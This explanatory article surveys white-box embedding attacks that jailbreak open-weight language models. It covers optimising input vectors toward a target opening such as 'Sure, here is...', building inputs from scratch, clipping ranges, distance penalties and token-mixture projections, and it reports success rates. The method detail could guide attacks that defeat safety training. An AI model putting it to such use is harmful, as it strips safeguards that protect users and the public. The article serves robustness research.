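# Adversarial input embeddings optimised from scratch, and how they lose the specific request

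## What does it mean to optimise a model's input embeddings?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Before the network can process a sentence, software cuts the sentence into pieces and replaces each piece with a long list of numbers, called its *input embedding*. People who use a chatbot through a website control only the words. Someone who has a copy of the model can also adjust the numbers directly, little by little, until the model becomes very likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. Researchers call this an embedding attack when the aim is to get a reply that the model's safety training would otherwise prevent. The procedure also has benign uses, and it was first used for one of them.

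Optimising the input embeddings makes a chosen opening for the reply likely, but does not by itself make the rest of the reply answer any particular question. The rest is least likely to do so when the optimiser builds the whole input from random numbers, with no question in it.

### From text to vectors

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which can be common words, fragments of rarer ones or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores one vector for each in a large table, the embedding matrix. The software splits the question "How do I prune a rose bush?" into perhaps eight tokens, copies the eight matching rows out of the table and stacks them. A prompt of n tokens, with d numbers per vector, becomes an n-by-d grid, written E from here on. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which optimises inputs to make replies safer, stresses that the model conditions on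 this grid and not on the tokens, and describes the input layer as giving more control over the model than the usual picture of a lookup table suggests. The table has a finite number of rows, but the network will process any vector of the right length, and almost no possible vector matches a row.

At its output, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

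A model trained only to predict internet text makes a poor assistant. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that such a model does not reliably follow instructions, and that it reproduces the toxicity in its training data. Developers therefore train it further. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical sequence. The model first learns from a small set of ideal replies. People then compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the first model towards replies that the second model scores highly.

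The model learns to refuse during this further training. When it receives a request that the developer disallows, the trained model puts high probability on first tokens such as "I'm sorry". A refusal, like any other reply, therefore depends on which opening tokens are likely given E. Developers can train on only a finite set of examples, while the space of inputs is effectively unbounded. Ordinary safety training includes no vectors that lie between the rows of the embedding matrix.

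### Who can do it

To work out how to change E, an attacker needs access to the inside of the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. The literature calls the access used in embedding optimisation white-box, though the method needs rather less than full knowledge. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, list the requirements as the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the embedding layer, the ability to run the network forwards, and the gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings. The attacker needs no training data and never alters the weights.

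Anyone can get that access to an open-weight model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes such a model as a downloadable file that nobody can recall, whereas users reach a closed model only through its developer's interface. That interface usually takes text and does the table lookup itself, so users can't supply their own vectors, although the network behind it could process them. vLLM, a program for running models on a server, accepts ready-made prompt embeddings if the operator enables this option. An earlier version of its documentation advised doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape could crash the program.

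An attacker also cannot easily optimise vectors on an open model and use them on a closed one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) points out that different models have different embedding spaces, so the vectors do not transfer directly. The threat therefore falls on open-weight models, which the International AI Safety Report (2025) put less than a year behind the leading closed ones. These models were still vulnerable in 2026, when *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* reported unsafe replies from six of them with only random noise added to the prompt's embeddings.

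### The loss

An optimiser needs a number to push down. Let the *target string* be the opening words that the attacker wants, with tokens y₁ to yₘ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that string, given the input vectors:

L(E) = −log p(y₁, …, yₘ | E) = −[log p(y₁ | E) + log p(y₂ | E, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | E, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.08, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the product, is 2.53. If the optimiser raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the product becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32, and if it could raise them all to 1, the loss would be zero.

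The attacker aims only at a fixed opening because many wordings of a full reply could be satisfactory, and scoring a whole reply would mean generating it token by token, then tracing the input's effect back through the run for each token. A fixed opening needs only one forward run. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text continues producing it without further help. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption about affirmative openings, which seem to switch the model into a "mode" where it keeps complying.

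Zou and colleagues noticed a flaw in this shortcut early on. If the target is just the first word, "Sure", the optimiser could succeed with an input equivalent to "Nevermind, tell me a joke". The model would agree, but the *specific request*, the particular thing the user asked for, would no longer shape the reply. The input has then *lost the request*. To prevent this, they used a target that repeats the question, which for the rose bush would be "Sure, here is how to prune a rose bush". This ties the opening of the reply to the subject, but the loss still doesn't cover anything after the opening.

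### One step, with numbers

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each number in E, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. Training uses gradients to change the model's weights, but here they are used to change E while the weights stay fixed.

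Signed gradient descent keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry and moves every coordinate by the same fixed amount α, in the direction that lowers the loss:

E_new = E − α · sign(∇L(E))

Suppose a toy model's input is one vector with two coordinates, e = (0.1, 0.5), and the model produces the target with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s = 3e₁ − e₂. At the start s = −0.2, so p = 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. The gradient is −(1 − p) × (3, −1), or (−1.65, 0.55), and its signs are (−1, +1). With α = 0.1, the step subtracts (−0.1, +0.1) from e, giving (0.2, 0.4). Now s = 0.2, so p rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60.

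Both coordinates moved by 0.1, although the first matters three times as much as the second. Plain gradient descent with the same α would have moved them by 0.165 and 0.055. It would also have slowed down later, because the factor (1 − p) shrinks as the target becomes likely, whereas signed steps stay the same length. Schwinn and colleagues used the sign of the gradient for this reason in their 2023 attack. Without it, the attack still worked but needed about ten times as many iterations. Their paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would increase the loss. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) prints it with a minus sign. The toy vector would keep moving for as long as the optimisation ran, because no finite vector makes p exactly 1.

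### How far is far?

Whether an optimised vector is still "close" to the original depends on how distance is measured. If δ is the difference between the two vectors, its L2 norm is the straight-line distance between them, the square root of the sum of δ's squared coordinates. Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among those coordinates. The toy step δ = (0.1, −0.1) has an L2 norm of about 0.14 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. All the vectors within a distance ε of a token's original embedding form a *perturbation ball*, which is round under the L2 norm and a box under the L-infinity norm.

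The choice between the L-infinity and L2 norms hardly matters in two dimensions, but in a vector of 4,096 coordinates, shifting each by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 6.4. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial inputs on this effect. If a unit in the network multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.01 and n = 4,096, the sum changes by about 4.1, although each shift is trivial on its own.

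The same argument explains why the update rule uses the sign of the gradient. If the L-infinity norm is limited and the loss is roughly linear nearby, the best single step moves every coordinate to the edge of its allowed range. With an L2 limit, an attacker can instead divide the gradient by its L2 norm. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes both variants. The 2023 attack on chat models had no limit, while Li and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared L2 distance from the original embeddings.

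### Two lines of descent

Embedding attacks derive partly from earlier work on adversarial images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for the eye to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one step along the sign of the gradient is often enough. This method suits pixels because their values can change by small amounts, whereas there is no word a tenth of the way from "rose" to "bush". When Carlini and colleagues tried existing text attacks in 2023, the better of the two succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a safety-trained chat model. They also showed that such attacks missed adversarial inputs that were known to exist, so the low figure was weak evidence of safety. Models that accept images were much easier to attack.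 These models convert an image into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, so an attacker can make small, continuous changes to the language model's input by altering pixels.

The method also draws on prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a small number of parameters. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze a model, placed a few free vectors in front of each input text and trained only those vectors to make the correct answers likely. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors had 20,480 trainable numbers. An attacker can use nearly the same mathematics, mainly changing which text the vectors make more likely. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such attacks were relatively trivial to construct, but did not pursue them because the vectors usually correspond to no text and public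 chatbots would not accept them.

Schwinn and colleagues took up the discarded case later that year, in an early account of the embedding attack on chat models. They argued that a person who wants to produce misinformation or malicious code in bulk can use an open model and doesn't need a closed chatbot. Against Llama2-7b-chat, with no limit on distance, they triggered the target response for every request in a standard benchmark, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes.

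That result counts replies that open with the target string. Some of them then repeated one phrase over and over, which the researchers expected to fix by adding a penalty for improbable output. In another trial, using an attack on ordinary tokens, they deleted the instruction and left its subject only in the target string. They found the model difficult to attack that way.

### Four places to act

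An optimiser can work on four different parts of the input, and the choice decides what is left to carry the request.

| What the optimiser changes | What the model receives | What carries the request |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added to the prompt | E, then rows copied from the embedding matrix | The prompt, unchanged |
| Free vectors added to the prompt | E, then vectors with any values | The prompt, unchanged |
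| The prompt's own vectors | E + δ | The original vectors, as far as δ leaves them intact |
| The whole input | New vectors, started from random vectors or tokens | The target string alone |

Added tokens are the hardest to find. Zou and colleagues use the gradient to shortlist replacements for each added token, test a sample of them and keep the one with the lowest loss. The result is text that anyone can paste into a closed chatbot. In their comparison, PEZ, one of the methods that optimise vectors freely and then convert them to real tokens, never produced the exact target.

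*Soft Prompt Threats* appends optimised vectors, which need not correspond to text, to an unchanged instruction. Li and colleagues instead modify the instruction's own vectors. Both are forms of *anchored optimisation*, which keeps the prompt's embeddings fixed or keeps the result close to them. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) optimises an entire input *from scratch*, without a prompt. If the target output is "Sure, here is how to prune a rose bush", the starting input contains nothing about roses.

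## How does optimisation from scratch work, and what did it produce?

Zihao Xu and colleagues published the method in July 2024, in the paper on clipped inputs. A master's thesis from June 2024, *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense* (Xu, 2024), describes it at length. Xu argues that once the attacker has fixed the opening of the reply, the question no longer matters, so the optimiser may as well build the entire input.

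To test this, Xu took 60 questions, each paired with an opening for its answer, and used only the openings as target strings. Xu added "Step 1" to the end of each opening, which makes it easier to judge the quality of the content that follows. A harmless equivalent would be "Sure, here is how to prune a rose bush: Step 1".

### Three ways to start

Xu compared three kinds of starting input for the optimiser. The first was the embeddings of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The second was random vectors drawn around the vocabulary's mean embedding. The third was half of each, joined end to end. The inputs were 1, 40 or 100 vectors long, and the third kind was possible only at lengths 40 and 100.

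For the second kind, Xu computes the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over all the tokens in the vocabulary, then draws a new value from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens whose first coordinates are 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.00. Their mean is 0.01 and their standard deviation is about 0.016, so roughly two-thirds of the draws will fall between −0.006 and 0.026. Each number in the resulting vector is plausible on its own, but the whole vector almost certainly matches no token's embedding.

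Xu had first tried drawing embeddings from a simpler distribution, a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which does not depend on the vocabulary. In the toy case, a typical draw would lie about sixty standard deviations from the tokens. Optimisation still brought the loss below 0.0001, which means that the model gave the target string a probability above 99.99%. After the target, however, the model repeated itself.

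The three labels describe only how the input starts. The optimiser then applies the signed step explained earlier to every coordinate of every vector at once, for up to 1,000 steps. An input that began as real tokens stops matching any text after the first step. Nothing limits how far the vectors can move in these runs. The clipping in the July paper's title was added to the same loop later.

### What counts as a success

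The loss covers only the target string, so someone has to read what the model writes after it. Xu sorted the outputs into five patterns. The examples in this table are invented and use the target about roses.

| Pattern | Example | Does it pass Xu's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | "eng eng lamp lamp Roth Roth", with no target string | No |
| Repetition | The target, then "cut cut cut cut cut" | No |
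| Irrelevant text | The target, then a recipe for a cake | Yes |
| Refusal after the target | The target, then "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" | No |
| Intended output | The target, then directions for pruning | Usually |

Under this rule, an output succeeds if it begins with the target string, if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and if no more than half of the tokens after the target are repeats. Xu states that these criteria exclude every pattern except the intended one.

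The success criteria don't exclude irrelevant text. Suppose the model produces the target about pruning and continues: "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees. Mix flour with butter, then add two eggs and a little milk. Bake for half an hour until golden." This counts as a success because the opening is right, there is no refusal, and none of the 25 words after the target occurs twice, even though the continuation doesn't help someone who asked about roses. Gibberish after the target would also pass if it weren't too repetitive.

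The rule can also reject a good answer. A long, useful guide to pruning will contain "the" and "cut" many times, and the thesis does not specify how it counts repeated tokens. If every occurrence after the first counts, more than half the tokens in ordinary prose could be repeats once it runs to a few hundred words. The rule would also reject a helpful sentence that includes a phrase on the refusal list.

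Elsewhere in the thesis, in a comparison of attacks that use ordinary text, Xu did check relevance. Xu hand-labelled 1,068 replies and marked a harmful reply as a failure if it did not answer the question. A classifier trained on those labels reached 92% accuracy, against 87% for GPT-4. Xu did not use the classifier on the embedding attack, judging the outputs too different from its training data, so the embedding results had no check on relevance. Later work usually does this check with a judge model, a language model that reads the reply.

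Li and colleagues instead count an attempt as successful if the model supplies what the original prompt requested, even if the target never appears in the reply. They use the target only to guide the optimiser. From-scratch optimisation has no original prompt to compare the reply with, although an evaluator could use the question that Xu set aside.

### The results without clipping

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the researchers' chosen rule for success. Xu reports it after 100, 500 and 1,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and for Vicuna, a model of the same size made by training LLaMA further.

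| Length and starting input | LLaMA: step 100 / 500 / 1,000 | Vicuna: step 100 / 500 / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, random token | 75% / 87% / 85% | 63% / 82% / 75% |
| 1, random vector | 68% / 90% / 88% | 62% / 85% / 87% |
| 40, random tokens | 77% / 53% / 58% | 75% / 65% / 65% |
| 40, random vectors | 78% / 68% / 60% | 83% / 75% / 72% |
| 40, mixture | 83% / 70% / 62% | 75% / 67% / 62% |
| 100, random tokens | 67% / 42% / 27% | 62% / 42% / 32% |
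| 100, random vectors | 72% / 38% / 18% | 70% / 45% / 28% |
| 100, mixture | 65% / 40% / 30% | 72% / 47% / 38% |

Each of the 60 targets accounts for 1.7 percentage points. For 100 random vectors on LLaMA, the fall from 72% to 18% means 11 successes instead of 43. For a single random vector, the extra steps raise the number of successes from 41 to 54, and it then slips only to 53.

The choice of starting input matters much less. At step 100, the three kinds of 100-vector input succeed on 40, 43 and 39 of the 60 LLaMA targets, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Results on Vicuna vary with length in the same way, but Vicuna is built from LLaMA, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

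The thesis also reports a 100% success rate on LLaMA for an input of 100 random tokens, the same set-up that scores 67%, 42% and 27% in the table. The 100% figure counts a target as solved if the output passed at any step of the run, whereas each figure in the table counts only the outputs at a single checkpoint. An attacker who reads the outputs during the run can stop at a good one, so the decline is less of an obstacle in practice than it appears from the table. But checking many outputs per target also makes it more likely that an irrelevant one passes.

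The rates also don't show how the failures divide among the patterns. Xu attributes the decline mainly to repetition, which fits the printed example, where the model produces the target and then keeps repeating one word. The number of passing outputs that were cake recipes is unknown.

### Why more vectors and more steps overfit the target

Xu uses the term overfitting for cases where the input makes the target string increasingly likely while the text after it gets worse. The term comes from model training, where a model with many parameters and few examples can memorise the examples without learning anything more general. Here the only example is the target, which is perhaps twenty tokens long, while one LLaMA vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers and 100 vectors have 409,600.

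*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much text a freely optimised vector can encode. One vector was optimised so that a frozen model would reproduce a given passage. Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens of a novel, at 99% accuracy, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. An input of 40 or 100 vectors can therefore encode far more than one short opening, and the loss does not determine how the optimiser uses the remaining capacity.

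Many inputs also fit the same target equally well. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, got frozen models to produce hundreds of correct tokens in one forward pass from just two learned vectors, and found that the vectors for a given text were not unique. Two inputs could have the same loss on the rose target and lead to quite different text after it.

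In Xu's explanation, longer inputs start with a lower loss and reduce it faster, perhaps because they give the model more information to use, so they overfit sooner. Signed steps probably make this worse, because they stay the same size even when the loss can barely fall any further. Xu also observed that without clipping, the input's Frobenius norm (the L2 norm over the whole grid) grew and the computation occasionally became unstable. The thesis leaves open whether that growth is what spoils the output.

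Later optimisation steps can also weaken attacks when the question stays in the input. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks from the last step did worse than earlier ones in every scenario they tested.

Spare capacity can't be the full explanation, though, because a single vector also has plenty of it. Xu describes short inputs as a regulariser, a restriction that discourages overfitting, but they may just overfit later. The single vector starts from a higher loss and was still improving between steps 100 and 500, and the drop from 90% to 88% amounts to one target. Running it well past step 1,000 would help distinguish these explanations.

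The thesis also suggests that the optimised vectors lie in regions that training didn't cover, where the model can't generate sensible text. Xu tried to repair the output by finding a direction in the model's internal activations associated with repetition and subtracting it. This produced a jumble of repeated fragments, and the thesis's printed examples of random text come from this experiment.

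### Evidence from newer models

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on more recent models, though it doesn't study attacks. It fitted one vector to the first token of a harmless text, then to the first two, and so on, until the model could no longer reproduce the text perfectly. To test how such a vector affects the model's other abilities, it then fitted one to the text of a benchmark question and placed it in front of that same text.

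Adding the vector reduced the model's accuracy, which should not have happened if the vector carried the meaning of the question. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best of four continuations, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a version of the MMLU exam where the model writes its answer, accuracy dropped to almost zero and none of the answers were readable. A random vector barely reduced accuracy on that exam.

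That last comparison counts against the idea that unfamiliar vectors are enough to disrupt a model, since the damage came from the fitting. But unfamiliarity alone might still explain Xu's runs, because their inputs consisted entirely of odd vectors, a much greater disturbance than one odd vector next to an ordinary question.

Tarasov and colleagues also traced the damage to the model's early layers. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and they blocked the rest of the text from drawing on the fitted vector in some layers but not others. Blocking access in the first several layers restored normal HellaSwag accuracy but progressively destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the target text. Blocking it only in the late layers, where attention to the vector was highest, changed little. So the early computations that make the model reproduce the target also interfere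 with its ordinary use of the prompt. The result held on two smaller model families, Pythia and SmolLM2. On Gemma 3, fewer than 7% of the fits to benchmark questions succeeded, which leaves little to compare.

Their work also shows why a low loss does not guarantee even the target string. The loss scores each target token as if the model had produced all the earlier ones correctly. When the model generates freely, it builds on its own output, so one early mistake can ruin everything after it. With vectors fitted to 1,568 tokens at once, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly when given the true preceding text, but only 40% on average when generating freely. An attack with a low loss can therefore still fail the first part of Xu's success rule.

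None of this replicates the from-scratch attack. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, lists the July 2024 paper in its catalogue of attacks and notes that no independent reproduction is documented. A vendor's catalogue is weak evidence that no replication exists, but there also appears to be no published replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. Li and colleagues compared their own attack with three others on four newer models in April 2026. They discuss optimisation from scratch as earlier work but leave it out of the comparison.

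## What does clipping do, and what does it leave undone?

Vectors that an optimiser can move freely tend to drift away from the region where real tokens lie. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found this even in harmless prompt tuning, where the learned vectors ended up in parts of the embedding space separate from natural language. In Xu's unclipped runs, where the vectors could move without limit, the longer inputs did worse as the optimisation went on. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* adds one operation to the loop to prevent this. After every signed step, the program moves any coordinate outside a permitted range back to the edge of that range.

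### The rule

The range comes from the same two statistics that Xu used to draw random starting vectors. Let μⱼ be the mean of coordinate j over all the tokens in the vocabulary, and σⱼ its standard deviation. Clipping keeps that coordinate, in every input vector, within

μⱼ − ασⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ μⱼ + ασⱼ

The multiplier α, which is different from the step length in the update rule, sets the width of the range. Clipping leaves values inside the range unchanged and replaces any value outside it with the nearer bound.

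Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With α = 5, clipping keeps it between −0.1 and 0.1. The paper's step is 0.009, so a coordinate that starts at the mean and always moves upwards reaches 0.099 after eleven steps. The twelfth would take it to 0.108, so clipping sets it to 0.1, where it stays until the sign of its gradient changes. Without clipping, the coordinate has no limit, and 1,000 steps in one direction would take it to 9, which is 450 standard deviations from the mean. Few coordinates would travel that far, since their gradients change sign along the way.

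The paper's notation is slightly confusing here because it labels squared values, which are variances, as standard deviations. The text makes clear that the intended values are standard deviations. With variances, the range in this example would extend only 0.002 either side of the mean, less than a quarter of a single step.

### How large is the box?

The permitted ranges for one vector form a box centred on the vocabulary's mean embedding. The box extends much further than the real tokens do, so a vector can stay within five standard deviations and still lie well away from them.

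The average squared distance of a token from the mean is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, σ₁² + … + σ_d². The square root of this sum, R, is the root-mean-square distance of a token from the mean. At a corner of the box, every coordinate is ασⱼ away from its mean, so the corner is √(α²σ₁² + … + α²σ_d²) = αR from the mean. If all 4,096 coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.02, R would be 1.28, and the corners would be 6.4 from the mean with α = 5 and 25.6 with α = 20.

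Hardly any tokens lie much further out than R. In the LessWrong post *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) measured the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with 4,096 numbers per vector. Almost all of its 50,257 tokens were at a distance close to 1 from their mean, and the furthest were at about 1.3. Commenters explained that this is normal in high dimensions, because a squared distance is a sum of thousands of terms whose highs and lows mostly cancel out. A corner at α = 5 would therefore be nearly four times as far from GPT-J's mean as its most remote token.

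Signed steps also push vectors towards the corners, because any coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign ends up at a bound, whether or not it matters much to the target.

Clipping limits how far each number can move, but all 4,096 numbers in each vector can still change. Setting each one to either its minimum or its maximum already gives 2 to the power of 4,096 different vectors. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests a defence against embedding attacks, instead limits how many numbers the attacker can change, for instance 112 of the 3,584 in each vector of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers had first examined successful, unrestricted attacks on existing prompts and found that the vectors' length and direction had barely changed from the original embeddings. This left little room to control the attack's strength by limiting distance.

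The clipping bounds depend on the model's embeddings but the step size doesn't, so the settings that worked on LLaMA can't simply be copied to another model. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) measured the average length of a token's embedding, as the network receives it, in six language models. It ranged from 1.03 to 80.7. The largest figure was for Gemma-2-2B, whose embeddings have 2,304 coordinates, so a typical coordinate is about 1.7 in size. If the vocabulary's mean is near zero, the bound for α = 5 would be about 8.4 from that mean, and an optimiser working at that scale in steps of 0.009 would need over 900 steps to cover the distance. In a run of 1,000 steps, clipping would hardly do anything.

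### What clipping did to the success rates

The paper reports clipping results for LLaMA only. The 60 targets come from a benchmark in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which doubled the size of an earlier benchmark. Single-vector runs start from a random vector, and runs with more than one vector start from the half-and-half mixture of random tokens and random vectors.

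| Length | α | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no clipping | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 7 | 32% | 52% | 63% |
| 1 | 10 | 63% | 73% | 85% |
| 1 | 20 | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | no clipping | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 | 5 | 82% | 87% | 83% |
| 40 | 7 | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| 40 | 10 | 82% | 58% | 62% |
| 100 | no clipping | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 5 | 70% | 58% | 60% |
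| 100 | 7 | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 67% | 47% | 45% |

At step 1,000, clipping with α = 5 raises the number of successes out of 60 targets from 37 to 50 for 40 vectors, and from 18 to 36 for 100 vectors. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce gaps this large. For a single vector, the same setting reduces successes from 53 to 5. A much wider box, with α = 20, gives 57 successes for a single vector, the best result in the table but only four more than without clipping.

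For the longer inputs, clipping mainly keeps the success rate from falling as optimisation continues. An unclipped input of 40 vectors succeeds on 83% of targets at step 100, the same rate as a clipped one at step 1,000. With 100 vectors, the rates are 65% for the unclipped input at step 100 and 60% for the clipped one at step 1,000. An attacker who stopped after 100 steps without clipping would do about as well as one who clipped for 1,000 steps.

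Clipping has opposite effects at different input lengths because it reduces overfitting but also leaves less room to search. A single vector has to produce the whole target string. Under a strict limit, there may be no vector that does so, or none that the optimiser can find, and the paper suggests that short inputs struggle to approximate the target in this case. An input of 40 vectors has forty times as many numbers to adjust, so it can make the target likely while each number stays near the mean. Loosening the limit then mostly allows more overfitting. With α = 10, the 40-vector input does no better at step 1,000 than with no clipping.

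The paper recommends α = 7 as the most effective value in general, but at step 1,000 it is not the sole best choice at any length. A value of 5 beats it by one target at length 40 and ties with it at length 100, and 20 is far ahead at length 1. The recommended 7 is better understood as a compromise for someone who wants a single setting.

These rates use the success rule described earlier, which doesn't check relevance, so it is unknown how many of the 13 extra successes at length 40 are about the right subject.

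### A penalty instead of a wall

A box doesn't affect a coordinate until it reaches the edge. A penalty on distance acts everywhere, and grows as the vector moves out. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, add a term to the loss for each optimised vector e:

λ‖e − ē‖²

Here ē is the vocabulary's average embedding, ‖e − ē‖ is the L2 distance from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A coordinate that affects the target can still move away from the average, but doing so increases the penalty. A coordinate that doesn't affect the target drifts back toward the average, whereas under clipping it stays wherever the last steps left it.

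In their experiments, Jacob Chacko and colleagues replace this formula with weight decay, a slightly different method that shrinks every coordinate a little towards zero at each step. If each step multiplies a coordinate by 0.995, then 100 steps with no opposing gradient reduce a value of 0.1 to about 0.06. The researchers treat the two methods as equivalent because all the coordinates of Llama 2's average embedding lie close to zero in their plot.

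But small coordinates can add up to a long vector. mwatkins found that in GPT-J the average embedding is about 1.72 from zero, while a typical token is only about 1 from the average. If a vector of length 1.72 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each is about 0.027, which would look close to zero on most plots. In such a model, weight decay would pull vectors toward zero and away from the middle of the vocabulary.

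The decay helped, whatever it pulls towards. The attack keeps the request as ordinary text, adds 20 optimised vectors after it and then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. Jacob Chacko and colleagues tested it on 200 requests and counted a success only if one judge model classified the reply as harmful and as doing what the request asked, and a second gave it a high score for harm. On Vicuna, the success rate was 17.5% without decay, 48% with a moderate amount and 36% with twice as much. On Llama 2, the corresponding rates were 26.5%, 31.5% and 34.5%. Vicuna's results fit the same trade-off as clipping, since too strong a pull leaves too little room to search.

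But the penalty on distance did not make the optimised vectors themselves safe to use. For three requests, the paper prints the model's reply to the raw vectors next to its reply to the nearest tokens. With the raw vectors, the model produced the target string, or something close to it, and then repeated the same fragment again and again, while with the tokens it produced coherent text. Three chosen examples are little evidence of how often this happens, but they show that repetition can continue despite the penalty.

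### Mixtures of real tokens

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) keeps the input even closer to the vocabulary. It optimises a weight for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. For example, an input vector could be 70% "rose" and 30% "bush".

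A gradient step usually breaks these conditions, so a projection restores them by finding the nearest valid set of weights. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "rose", "bush" and "cake", with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a gradient step changes these to (0.9, 0.3, −0.1). The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. Here it subtracts 0.1, which gives (0.8, 0.2, 0) and removes "cake". Repeated projections remove most tokens. On one example prompt for the Falcon model, they reduced about 65,000 candidates per position to about ten.

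A second projection limits how evenly the weight can be spread across tokens. It uses the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads more evenly. The weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) have an index of 0.32, so with a limit of 0.2 the projection would move them to about (0.89, 0.11, 0). After each step, the program picks the token with the largest weight at every position, tests the resulting text on the model and keeps the best text so far.

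Geometrically, this is the strictest of the three limits. A weighted average can never be further from the vocabulary's mean than the furthest token in it, whereas a corner of the clipping box can be many times further. Mixtures tend to lie closer to the mean than individual tokens do. If the tokens point in unrelated directions from the mean, an even mixture of ten is about a third as far from it as a single token, and an even mixture of the whole vocabulary is the mean itself. The Gini limit exists because a vector much closer to the mean than the tokens are may behave differently from any text the attacker could eventually use.

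After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, the method succeeded on 87% of prompts, compared with 83% for the token-swapping search of Zou and colleagues. Success was judged by looking for refusal phrases. Most of the method's advantage over an older gradient method came from optimising weights. Adding the Gini limit lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

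The later *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) simplified the arithmetic by multiplying each weight by exp(−η × its gradient), where η is the step size, and then dividing the results by their total. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with gradients of (−1, 0, 1) and η = 1, the new weights are about (0.78, 0.17, 0.04). This keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1, so a later version, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), presents the method as needing no separate projection to ensure this. Unlike the subtraction above, multiplication never brings a weight to exactly zero.

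### The same limits for every request

The means and standard deviations that define the clipping box, the point towards which the penalty pulls, and the list of tokens available for mixing all depend only on the embedding matrix. They stay the same when an attacker switches from a target about pruning roses to one about repairing bicycles, so they contain no information about a particular request. That information has to come from the target string or from text that stays in the prompt. Chacko et al. and Geisler et al. both keep the request as text, so their success rates don't show that staying near the vocabulary preserves the request.

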